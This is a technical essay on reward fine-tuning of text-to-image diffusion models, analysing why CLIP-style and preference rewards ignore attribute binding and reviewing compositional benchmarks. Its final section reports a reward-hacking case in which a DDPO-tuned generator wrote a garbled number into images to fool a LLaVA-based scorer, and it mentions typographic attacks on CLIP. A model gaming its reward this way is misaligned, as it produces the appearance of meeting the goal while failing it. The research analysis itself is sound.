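This method normalises rewards per prompt, as DDPO does, but DDPO compares each image with a running record of earlier ones, some from older versions of the model, whereas this method compares it with images the same version has just drawn for the same prompt. Once all of those images contain the book and the vase, the group immediately stops showing any difference in reward between including and omitting an object. Normalisation then scales up the remaining reward differences, from colours or gloss, to the usual range. If all the rewards in a group are identical, the model learns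 nothing from it.

The advantage $A_i$ still applies equally to every step of image $i$, so GRPO has the same credit-assignment problem as DDPO. *DRM* (2026) tries to solve this with a scorer built from a diffusion model, which can rate noisy, unfinished images as well as finished ones and so allows a separate reward for each step. In principle, the steps that place the vase could then be rewarded separately, if the scorer can distinguish the right place from the wrong one.

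## Theory: what a reward blind to word order can and cannot change

A pure bag-of-words reward gives the same score to images with correct and swapped colours, and a lower score to images with a missing object. A short calculation shows that KL-regularised tuning on this reward should make images with a missing object rarer without changing the base model's ratio of correct to swapped colours. The calculation relies on idealised assumptions, and where they fail, tuning can make binding worse or better.

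### The optimum of KL-regularised tuning

For a prompt $c$, tuning with a KL penalty looks for the distribution of images $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x,c)]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(p(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the base model. (DPOK puts a weight $\alpha$ on the reward as well, so its $\beta/\alpha$ plays this role.) If $p$ can be any distribution at all, the best choice is

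$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)\,\exp(r(x,c)/\beta)}{Z(c)},$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one substitution, which *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) spells out. Writing the reward in terms of $p^*$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is zero only when $p=p^*$.

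*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this optimum as a reweighting of the base model's samples. In principle, one could get it without any training by drawing an enormous number of images from the base model and keeping each with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Ideal tuning therefore changes how often images appear but adds none that the base model could not already produce.

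For two images $a$ and $b$, $Z(c)$ cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(a\mid c)}{p^*(b\mid c)}=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(a\mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(b\mid c)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a,c)-r(b,c)}{\beta}\Big).$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio keeps its base value for every $\beta$. If this holds for every pair of correct and swapped images, accuracy given presence also stays the same, however weak the penalty. The same applies to count (one vase or three) and position (left or right), as long as the scorer rates the alternatives equally.

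A scorer that gives correct and swapped images the same average score can still favour the group whose scores vary more, because the exponential gives extra weight to high scores. If a group's scores are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its average weight is $\exp(m/\beta+s^2/2\beta^2)$. With $\beta=0.1$, equal means, and standard deviations of 0.1 for correct images and 0.2 for swapped ones, the average weight of the swapped images is about 4.5 times that of the correct ones.

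### A worked example

In this invented example, the base model omits an object in 40% of images for one prompt, gets everything right in 30% and swaps the colours in 30%. An image that omits an object has reward 0. The table shows the ideal optimum for several rewards and penalties.

| Reward for correct | Reward for swapped | $\beta$ | Object missing | Correct | Swapped | Accuracy given presence |
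|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | | | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8% | 46% | 46% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8% | 42% | 51% | 45% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8% | 51% | 42% | 55% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 73% | 27% | 73% |

With equal rewards and $\beta=0.5$, tuning makes each image with both objects $e^2\approx7.4$ times more likely relative to an image without them. Correct images and binding errors each rise from 30% to 46%. The model assigns colours exactly as well as before, but an evaluation that counts only correct images will show that binding improved, and one that counts only swapped images will show that it got worse.

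If the reward is blind to word order, the binding score can't exceed the base model's binding accuracy when both objects are present, which is 50% here. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, dividing GenEval's binding score by its two-object score gives about 0.19, so tuning could raise the binding score from 0.07 to about 0.19 just by including both objects more often. This estimate is rough, but a much larger gain would suggest that the reward does respond to binding.

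If the reward slightly favours swapped images, the result changes by an amount that depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, the gain in presence outweighs the loss in binding, and 42% of images are correct, compared with 30% for the base model. As $\beta$ falls, the share of correct images peaks at $\beta\approx0.42$, drops below 30% at about 0.12, and reaches 27% at 0.1. It declines because presence cannot rise above 100%, so further gains in presence eventually stop offsetting the growing preference for swapped images.

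If the reward instead favors the correct binding by the same small margin, the model reaches 73% correct at $\beta=0.1$. Whether weakening the penalty helps or harms binding therefore depends on the sign of a score difference that may be tiny.

### Why CLIP's score might be blind to binding

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that, even with perfect encoders, no model can represent binding properly if it compares one unit vector per image with one per text, as CLIP does.

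Their argument starts with an image of two objects. Its vector should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from those of all others, and they show that the best position is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length 1. Next they treat a coloured object as the plain object plus a small step towards the colour word. Writing $\mathbf{v}$ for image vectors and $\mathbf{t}$ for text vectors, a red book is

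$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{red book}}=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{book}}+p\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{red}},$$

and a yellow vase is $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{vase}}+q\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{yellow}}$, with small positive $\delta$. The picture with both is proportional to

$$(1-\delta)(\mathbf{v}_{\text{book}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{vase}})+p\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{red}}+q\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{yellow}}.$$

A yellow book and a red vase add up to the same vector as a red book and a yellow vase, so the two pictures get the same score for any caption. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues derive a contradiction from three images. The first and second images have an object in the same location, and the first and third show the same relation between objects.

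Their conditions don't include counting, but the same reasoning applies to it. If three vases contributed three copies of one vector, rescaling to length 1 would erase the number.

The conclusion is stated more generally than the proof supports. Kang and colleagues' basic requirement is only that an image be more similar to the words for objects it contains than to other words. To derive the exact sum, they also assume that the encoder places each image at the single best point for recognising objects. A vector slightly off that point could still meet the basic requirement while encoding which colour goes with which object.

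In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained models that do this. The models were pairs of encoders built like CLIP's and trained from scratch on synthetic scenes of up to two objects. The test was whether they ranked the objects in a scene above objects made by swapping their attributes. Every test object was a combination of attributes that had not appeared in training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect when the training data included 40% of them instead of 30%. The successful models combined attributes by multiplication as well as addition, so red-times-book and red-times-vase gave different vectors.

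This shows that the one-vector design permits binding, not that CLIP achieves it. Uselis and colleagues tried to reconstruct CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes by adding one vector per attribute or object type, with no record of which attribute belonged to which object. The sums accounted for 84% of the variation in text vectors and 71% in image vectors. With a separate vector for each combination, such as "red book", the figures rose to 92% and 84%. CLIP's vectors therefore carry some information about pairing.

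That information may not reach the score. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained simple linear classifiers to read off a named object's attribute from the image vector alone. They were right at least 95% of the time, even though CLIP's own score chose between correct and swapped captions almost at random. The two findings are compatible because the score difference between a correct and a swapped image is

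$$(\mathbf{v}_{\text{correct}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{swapped}})\cdot\mathbf{t},$$

which is zero whenever the difference between the image vectors is perpendicular to the caption vector $\mathbf{t}$. The reward can thus be blind although the image encoder is not. It also suggests a cheap repair, and Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching by applying a single linear transformation to the text vectors.

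Like CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 encode the image and the text as separate vectors, so these arguments apply to them too, although training on human choices may have changed those vectors. ImageReward instead combines image and text through cross-attention, so Kang and colleagues' proof does not cover it, and it could in principle learn binding from its annotators' rankings.

### How the reward could come to favour errors

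Accuracy given presence can fall at the ideal optimum only if the reward favours wrong images over right ones. This could plausibly happen in at least three ways.

**Typical pairings.** Kang and colleagues' proof requires colours that suit both objects equally well, such as red and black for a car and a ball. They note that other attributes are typical of an object, as red is of an apple, and that the vector for "apple" already implies red. If the prompt is "a yellow strawberry and a red banana", an image with the colours swapped shows an ordinary strawberry and an ordinary banana, which a scorer probably recognises more confidently than the odd ones requested. The swapped image also matches all four words, so it may well score higher than a correct one. A preference model could learn the same bias from people who choose the more natural-looking image.

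The proof doesn't predict the direction of the effect, so this remains a conjecture. One could test it by comparing typical and unusual colour pairings before and after tuning. If the conjecture is right, the typical ones should improve and the unusual ones get worse.

A bag-of-words reward is higher when "red" is easier to detect, wherever the red is, so red light over the whole picture might raise the score while tinting a vase that should be yellow. Reward tuning does tend to strengthen colours. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning on HPSv2 produced oversaturated images. *NormGuard* (2026) traces a similar effect in flow models to the network's velocity outputs, which grow larger during reinforcement learning and give the decoded image excess brightness and colour. Stronger colours need not fall on the wrong objects, though, so it is a guess that oversaturation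 leads to colours leaking between objects.

**Group normalisation.** Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, use CLIPScore to show how strongly the normalisation in Flow-GRPO can amplify small differences. A group with scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 receives the same advantages (−1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342) as one with 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The gaps in the narrow group may be only scorer noise. Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage" and show that the gradient's size is proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ is the group's standard deviation.

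Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty. The exponent that shifts the odds between two images becomes $(r(a,c)-r(b,c))/(\beta s)$, so the effective penalty coefficient is $\beta s$. If $s$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as the missing objects appear, the same $\beta$ restrains the model 50 times less. Developers still use this set-up for large models. *JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning a 16-billion-parameter generator with group-normalised rewards for aesthetics and text-image agreement.

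Amplifying a preference for a style doesn't by itself harm binding at the optimum. If glossy and plain pictures have the colours right equally often, favouring gloss multiplies the probability of correct and swapped images by the same factor, so accuracy given presence doesn't change. It falls only if the favoured style is correlated with errors, for instance if the most saturated pictures are the ones where one colour covers both objects.

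If the score differences are random noise, they cancel out on average, but each batch still moves the weights, and enough of these moves could erode skills the reward doesn't protect.

### Training that stops before the optimum

Actual runs probably end far from the ideal optimum. Fan and colleagues' main settings for DPOK correspond to an effective $\beta$ of 0.001. At that value, raising the score of every swapped image by 0.01 would multiply the odds of a swap by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A run is more likely to end because the training budget runs out or the developer stops it than because the penalty has balanced the reward.

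Whether the invariance survives incomplete training depends on how the update works. Sun and colleagues derive the best small update when one measures its size by the change in the distribution of images. The probability of each image changes in proportion to its current probability times its advantage:

$$\delta p(x)\propto p(x)\,A(x).$$

A correct and a swapped image with equal rewards have equal advantages, so their probabilities change by the same percentage and their ratio stays constant. Repeating this update in tiny steps for a time $\tau$ gives $p_\tau(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\tau r(x)}$, which is the KL-regularised optimum with $1/\tau$ in place of $\beta$. In this idealised setting, stopping early and penalising KL produce the same series of models, so neither protects composition better. In the worked example with a lean towards swapped images, both would do best at the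 same point, with about 42% correct.

Ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple model that chooses among a few outcomes through a softmax and adjusts the softmax inputs to raise the expected reward. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p_i,p_j$ and advantages $a_i,a_j$, they prove that

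$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

With equal positive advantages, the more common outcome pulls ahead, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more.

As an example of the effect on binding, suppose a model starts with 40% missing objects, 20% correct and 40% swapped, and every picture with both objects gets a reward of 1. Once gradient ascent has reduced missing objects to 10%, the equation gives about 21% correct and 69% swapped. Accuracy given presence has fallen from 33% to 24%, even though the reward treats correct and swapped pictures identically. It would have risen if correct pictures had been more common than swapped ones at the start.

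Work on language models supports the same conclusion. A theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) states that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, GRPO and the plain policy gradient eventually put all probability on a single outcome. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, in a small simulation with three equally correct outputs, that GRPO widens the gap between the most common output and the others.

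The optimum with a KL penalty still has the base model's ratio of correct to swapped images, so the penalty could counteract drift away from that ratio. Early stopping only limits how far the ratio drifts.

It is unclear how well this simple model describes an image generator, which has no list of separate outcomes and whose weights affect all of its images at once. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Stable Diffusion v1.4 gets most two-colour prompts wrong, but it makes several kinds of error (swapped colours, colour leakage, and both objects in one colour). If each kind counts as a separate outcome, the correct picture might still be the most common.

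### A penalty on steps instead of images

The invariance argument also assumes a penalty on the distribution of finished images. DPOK and its successors penalise each denoising step instead, and *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can lead to a different optimum. Tuning doesn't change how often each starting noise comes up, so it reweights images separately for each starting noise and can't move probability from unpromising noise to promising noise.

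This can lower accuracy given presence even when the reward is completely blind. Suppose half of all starting noise is favourable and gives 10% missing objects, 50% correct and 40% swapped, while the other half gives 70%, 10% and 20%. The average is the 40%, 30% and 30% of the worked example. With reward 1 for presence and $\beta=0.5$, the separate optima average to 13% missing, 40% correct and 47% swapped. Accuracy given presence drops from 50% to 46%, although the ratio of correct to swapped images hasn't changed for either kind of noise. Most of the added pictures come from noise with which the model was already bad at colours. (Averaging over easy and hard prompts has the same effect, even with the ideal penalty.)

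Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the sampler adds enough fresh noise during sampling that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. The standard DDPM sampler, on which Fan and colleagues base their derivation, has this property in the limit of many small steps. The deterministic samplers usually used to generate images with flow models do not have it. The usual penalty on a flow model's velocities, like DPOK's penalty, can be positive even when the distribution of final images hasn't changed. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) therefore adds a term that acts directly on that distribution.

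### Learning across prompts

The formula for $p^*$ treats every prompt separately, as if the model could change its pictures of books and vases without affecting its pictures of dogs. In a real network all prompts share the same weights, so what the model learns from one prompt can affect its pictures for another.

A reward that is blind to word order on most prompts could still improve binding through transfer. If the scorer favours correct colours on some prompts, the model might learn to match each colour to its noun in general. Learning to include every named object might also help, if it makes the network use each noun phrase more fully, including the adjective. But if the scorer favours correct colours only when they are typical of the object, the model could learn to make every banana yellow, whatever the prompt asks for.

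Transfer can also hurt performance. When Sun and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 Dev with an existing GRPO method on prompts from HPSv2's dataset, its GenEval score dropped to 0.54, even though they did not train on GenEval's prompts.

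## Tests of the reward models on fixed images and captions

Tuning can repair or damage binding, depending on how the scorer rates a correct image against one with the same objects wrongly arranged. Researchers have measured this, or something close to it, without tuning a generator, by comparing the scores given to different pairings of fixed images and captions. CLIP reliably detects a wrong object, but when two captions contain the same words in a different order, its accuracy is only slightly above chance and sometimes below it. Preference models have much the same weakness. On a test of ranking two generated images by spatial layout, ImageReward, PickScore and a version of HPSv2 all perform at chance.

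### Choosing a caption for an image

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (attribution, relation and order), a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. Each case has one photograph and a choice of captions. The attribution part pairs a true caption with one that swaps the attributes, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The relation part swaps the nouns, as in "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on both parts.

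CLIP chose correctly in 62% of attribution cases and 63% of relation cases, but averaged only 56% over spatial relations. BLIP, the network from which ImageReward derives, reached 88% on attribution and 66% on spatial relations. In the order part, the scorer has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, so guessing gives 20%. CLIP was correct 46% of the time on captions from COCO and 59% on those from Flickr30k, both sets of captioned photographs.

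A reader can often spot the false caption in these tests without seeing the photograph, because it describes something implausible, such as an open cat or a crouching door. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. Between them, they beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten existing caption tasks. Implausible false captions make the tests easier, so they can't explain CLIP's low scores, but they do let a scorer improve on the tests by learning which sentences sound odd.

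Hsieh and colleagues built their own benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, by having ChatGPT rewrite COCO captions into false but natural ones and checking by hand that the new captions were false. They then scored each true caption and its false partner on plausibility and grammar, and discarded pairs until the true caption scored higher as often as the false one. On the remaining 7,512 pairs, the text-only models score about 50%, the same as guessing.

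The table gives the percentage of correct choices for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and for ViT-H/14, a larger CLIP trained on five times as many images. PickScore and HPSv2 are each fine-tuned from a ViT-H/14 CLIP.

| Change in the false caption | Pairs | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different object | 1,652 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Different attribute | 788 | 79 | 85 | 99 |
| Different relation | 1,406 | 65 | 72 | 97 |
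| Two objects swapped | 246 | 60 | 67 | 99 |
| Two attributes swapped | 666 | 62 | 73 | 100 |
| Extra object | 2,062 | 78 | 92 | 99 |
| Extra attribute | 692 | 72 | 86 | 99 |

Both models do best when the false caption names a different object, which a bag-of-words scorer could also detect. They do much worse on swaps, where such a scorer would perform at chance. Still, the larger CLIP scores 73% on swapped attributes, well above chance, so it is somewhat sensitive to binding. SugarCrepe has no counting category.

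A small course project at Stanford in 2026 did include counting. Three students took 100 captioned images from COCO and SugarCrepe and had a language model write six altered captions for each. They checked how often CLIPScore ranked the true caption above all six altered ones, which would happen 14% of the time by chance.

| Type of alteration | Images | True caption ranked first | True caption beats a single altered one |
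|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 35 | 40.0% | 77.6% |
| Counting | 30 | 53.3% | 77.8% |
| Spatial relation | 35 | 17.1% | 55.2% |
| All | 100 | 36.0% | 69.8% |

The spatial result is 6 of 35 images, compared with 5 expected from guessing. Across all images, the highest-scoring altered caption averaged 0.3051 and the true caption averaged 0.3038.

The better results for binding and counting need some caution, even apart from the small sample. Some of the altered captions replaced one attribute instead of swapping two, for example by changing the red book to a blue one. A scorer can score that caption lower because nothing in the picture is blue. Changing a number also changes a word, so CLIP could do fairly well on counting by associating "three" with the look of photographs typically captioned with that word, without counting objects.

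### Matching two images with two captions

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, designed a test that includes the choice between images. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The scorer rates all four combinations, and the benchmark derives three results from the ratings:

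- the *text score* is the share of examples in which the scorer prefers the right caption for both images;
- the *image score* is the share in which it prefers the right image for both captions;
- the *group score* is the share in which it does both.

Random ratings would give 25%, 25% and 16.7% on the three measures. Thrush and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP, scored 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%. Crowd workers scored between 85% and 90% on all three.

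Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, tested the preference models on the same examples and on EqBen, another benchmark of paired images and captions. They also tested their own scorer, VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image shows the caption.

| Scorer | Winoground text | Winoground image | Winoground group | EqBen image |
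|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| CLIPScore (ViT-L/14) | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 35.0 |
| PickScore | 23.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 39.3 |
| HPSv2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 26.4 |
| ImageReward | 42.8 | 15.3 | 12.8 | 36.4 |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 63.6 |

Training on human choices clearly hasn't solved the problem. It's harder to tell whether it made the problem worse, because the table has no score for the CLIP model that PickScore and HPSv2 started from. The table does include BLIP-2, which had a group score of 17.5, but ImageReward's lower score doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on the older BLIP, although Lin and colleagues describe it as a fine-tuned version of BLIP-2.

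Preference training did make the reward models better at judging simpler matches. Lin and colleagues measured how well each scorer separated images that people had judged to match their DrawBench prompts from images judged not to match. On this measure, where chance is 50, CLIPScore scored 49.1, HPSv2 63.1, ImageReward 70.4 and PickScore 72.3. Lin and colleagues note that the prompts in DrawBench and similar benchmarks have little compositional structure.

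On Winoground, CLIPScore's group score was 13.0 for examples involving attributes, 8.5 for spatial relations and 7.8 for counting, all below the chance level of 16.7. VQAScore's group scores for the same three skills were 59.4, 57.3 and 54.9.

Some Winoground examples are difficult for reasons other than composition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. The overall scores therefore somewhat overstate the binding problem. But these examples are a minority and can't explain why CLIP does much worse at choosing images than at choosing captions.

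### Why choosing an image is different

In reward tuning, the prompt stays fixed and the scorer compares images. ARO and SugarCrepe do the reverse. To see why this matters, label the two captions in a Winoground example $i=+1$ and $i=-1$, and the matching images $j=+1$ and $j=-1$. One can write any four scores as

$$s(C_i,I_j)=m+i\,c+j\,v+ij\,d.$$

Here $m$ is the average score, $c$ is the scorer's preference for the first caption regardless of the image, and $v$ is its preference for the first image regardless of the caption. Only $d$ depends on whether the caption and image belong together. An example counts towards the text score if $d>|c|$, and towards the image score if $d>|v|$. A model that uses only the text has $d=0$ and always fails both tests, so Winoground doesn't have the flaw that Hsieh and colleagues found in other benchmarks.

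CLIP's low image score means its general preference for one photograph usually outweighs the effect of the match. Caption tests can't detect this, because $v$ cancels when the image stays the same. During tuning, $c$ cancels and $v$ stays in the reward, even when DDPO or Flow-GRPO normalises the rewards for each prompt. A scorer could therefore pick the right caption for every image and still rank a pretty picture with swapped colours above a dull correct one.

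For a preference model, $v$ should be large by design, since the people whose preferences it was trained on were also judging how good the picture looked. HPSv2's poor image score fits this explanation. However, its text score is also far below chance, which a preference for attractive images can't explain because it doesn't affect the choice between captions.

A low image score doesn't imply that tuning would damage binding. If $d$ is positive on average and $v$ reflects only style, the reward still slightly favours correct compositions, but differences in style outweigh this preference.

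This decomposition also explains why the Stanford project subtracts the average score of the altered captions from the score of the true caption for the same image. The subtraction removes $v$. The students then tuned a generator on this difference.

### Ranking generated images

The photographs in these benchmarks also differ from the images a scorer rates during tuning, which may contain half-formed objects or none of the objects in the prompt. A more direct test gives the scorer two generated images for the same prompt.

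Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, built 365 such pairs. GPT-5 wrote a prompt with several spatial relations and then a copy with one to three of them changed. For example, a frying pan on the left burner and a kettle on the right one might trade places. The same image generator drew both versions, which limits differences in style, and people checked the results. A scorer passes if, given the original prompt, it scores the image made from that prompt higher than the other image.

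| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 50.9% |
| VQAScore | 60.3% |
| HPSv3 | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 95.8% |

HPSv2.1 is an updated version of HPSv2, and HPSv3 is a later preference model built on a vision-language model. Tang and colleagues trained their own scorer, SpatialScore, on 80,000 pairs made the same way as the test pairs, so its lead over Gemini may not carry over to other images.

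Random guessing on 365 pairs would usually score between 45% and 55%, so the first three scorers cannot be distinguished from guessing. At least for spatial relations, they behave much like the bag-of-words reward in the theory. On pairs with only one changed relation, the three scored between 43% and 46%, but there are too few of these pairs to conclude that they tend to score the wrong layout higher.

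Prompt length may account for part of the failure. Many of these prompts describe five or more objects over several sentences. CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens (word pieces), so PickScore and HPSv2.1 may sometimes not receive the part of the prompt that distinguishes the two images. They could do better on short prompts such as "a book left of a vase".

The scorers do better on a different measure. For *SpatialReward* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues had annotators label 500 prompt–image pairs as spatially correct or incorrect, then correlated each scorer's output with the labels.

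| Scorer | Spearman correlation | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.42 | 68% |
| ImageReward | 0.48 | 70% |
| UnifiedReward | 0.51 | 72% |
| VisionReward | 0.55 | 74% |
| SpatialReward | 0.63 | 79% |

UnifiedReward and VisionReward are general-purpose scorers based on vision-language models, while SpatialReward checks the layout with object detectors before it computes a score.

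ImageReward correlates at 0.48 with spatial judgements here but ranks layouts at chance in the other test. One likely reason is that a scorer can agree with annotators on many images just by marking down those with a missing object, as CLIPScore may do on GenEval. This should not help on Tang and colleagues' pairs, where both images are supposed to contain the same objects. The correlation also pools prompts, so a scorer can raise it by giving low scores to prompts that generators tend to get wrong. During tuning, neither ability helps a scorer choose between two images for the same prompt when both contain all the requested objects.

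*GenAI-Bench* (2024) has 1,600 prompts from professional designers that require skills such as counting, comparison and logic. People rated the generated images from 1 to 5, and the paper reports each scorer's pairwise accuracy, roughly how often it orders two images as the raters did. PickScore reached 56.2%, ImageReward 55.8% and HPSv2 49.6%. VQAScore reached 62.3% with an off-the-shelf model, so even this scorer often disagreed with the raters on these prompts.

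### Where CLIP loses the binding

The three main candidates for the source of the weakness are the training objective, the text encoder, and the final comparison of two separate vectors.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that CLIP's training rarely requires attention to word order, because a training batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order. To test this, they shuffled the words of captions in two standard image-search benchmarks, and most models lost little accuracy. Shuffling patches of the images had a similarly small effect.

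They then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding similar images to each batch and extra captions with swapped nouns, adjectives or other phrases. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved from 62% to 71% on the attribution part of ARO and from 63% to 81% on relations.

Much of that gain may come from learning to spot odd captions. When Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions, it scored 94% on the older kind of swap but only 76% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs, without false captions, reached 71% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Training with swapped captions therefore added about five points, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the gap between CLIP and people, who score 99.5%, unexplained.

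Preference models probably have a similar problem, because two generated images usually differ in many ways besides binding.

**The text encoder.** Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested whether a caption can be recovered from CLIP's single text vector. They trained a language model on a large set of web captions to reconstruct each caption from its vector alone, then tested it on new captions. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the model exactly reproduced 82% of captions like "an orange cat". The rate fell to 24% for captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog", 18% for those like "a cat to the left of a dog" and 0% for those like "two cats and four dogs".

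The reconstruction method itself can do much better. It recovered 93% of captions overall (excluding those with numbers or negations) from a text encoder specially trained to preserve the caption in one vector, compared with 28.5% from CLIP ViT-L/14. However, exact matching counts turning "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp" as a failure even though the number is right, so the zero for counting doesn't prove that the vector contains no information about number.

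Koishigarina and colleagues disagree that the encoders are at fault, at least for binding attributes to objects. Their linear classifiers read a named object's attribute from CLIP's text vector at least as well as from its image vector. The tests used synthetic two-object scenes with object-attribute combinations that the classifiers had not seen in training, so memorised pairs can't explain the result.

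A classifier might find traces of binding in almost any large vector, so Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. If these encoders kept no trace of the pairing, a classifier could only guess between the two colours in the scene and would be right about half the time. The classifier reached 66% on their image vectors and 85% on their text vectors, compared with 96% and 100% on CLIP's. The image result is therefore good evidence that CLIP encodes binding, but the text result is weaker evidence because most of the accuracy could be achieved with an encoder that was not trained to link attributes to objects.

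The two findings about text could both be true, because choosing one of eight colours for a known object is much easier than writing out an unfamiliar caption word for word. CLIP's text vector could contain enough information to choose the colour but too little to reproduce the caption. Koishigarina and colleagues did not test spatial relations or counting, so the text encoder may still be the bottleneck for errors of those kinds.

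VQAScore is further evidence that CLIP's image encoder isn't the main problem. The version with a Winoground group score of 46 uses a pretrained CLIP image encoder. But it passes features for many parts of the image to a language model, which processes them together with the question, instead of compressing the image to one vector and comparing that with the text. Lin and colleagues trained this version on 665,000 examples of visual instructions and questions, so the gain could come from the data as well as the design. ImageReward also processes text and image together, but its group score was only 12.8, which suggests that the design alone isn't enough.

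## What the authors of the tuning methods observed

The papers that introduced DDPO, DPOK, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp contain one clear case in which tuning raised the reward while the number of objects stayed wrong, and that reward was neither CLIP nor a preference model. With ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, the papers mostly describe images that match their prompts better, sometimes in colour and number as well as in object presence. They also describe noise, loss of variety and a gradual drift towards a uniform style when tuning goes too far.

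### Six turtles in writing, eight in the picture

Black and colleagues wanted to reward images for matching their prompts without collecting human labels. They had LLaVA, an open vision-language model, describe each image. They then compared the description with the prompt using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. They used its recall version, which pairs each word of the prompt with the most similar word in the description and averages the similarities. An image therefore scores well if LLaVA's description covers everything the prompt mentions.

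In one experiment, the prompts had the form "n animals". The model tuned with DDPO learned to raise its reward by writing the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. The published example shows eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas", and the garbled text led LLaVA to identify six.

This is a typographic attack, a weakness that researchers at OpenAI described in CLIP in 2021. In their best-known example, CLIP labelled an apple an iPod after they stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" to it. LLaVA processes images with a CLIP encoder, so a generator tuned on CLIPScore might well learn the same exploit, but none of the five papers reports a case.

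A reward that ignored number would not explain the turtle pictures, because it would give the model no reason to write "six" rather than "nine". LLaVA's descriptions did depend on the number, and since most pictures presumably contained turtles already, DDPO's normalisation would have made the number word a large part of the remaining training signal. The reward favoured the right count, but a written number could raise it without the right number of turtles. A scorer that passes counting tests on ordinary images could still fail this way, because those images rarely have a false number written on them.

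Black and colleagues don't report how often the writing appeared or how often the base model drew the right number of animals. The example shows that tuning can raise the reward while leaving a count wrong, but not whether the counts got worse.

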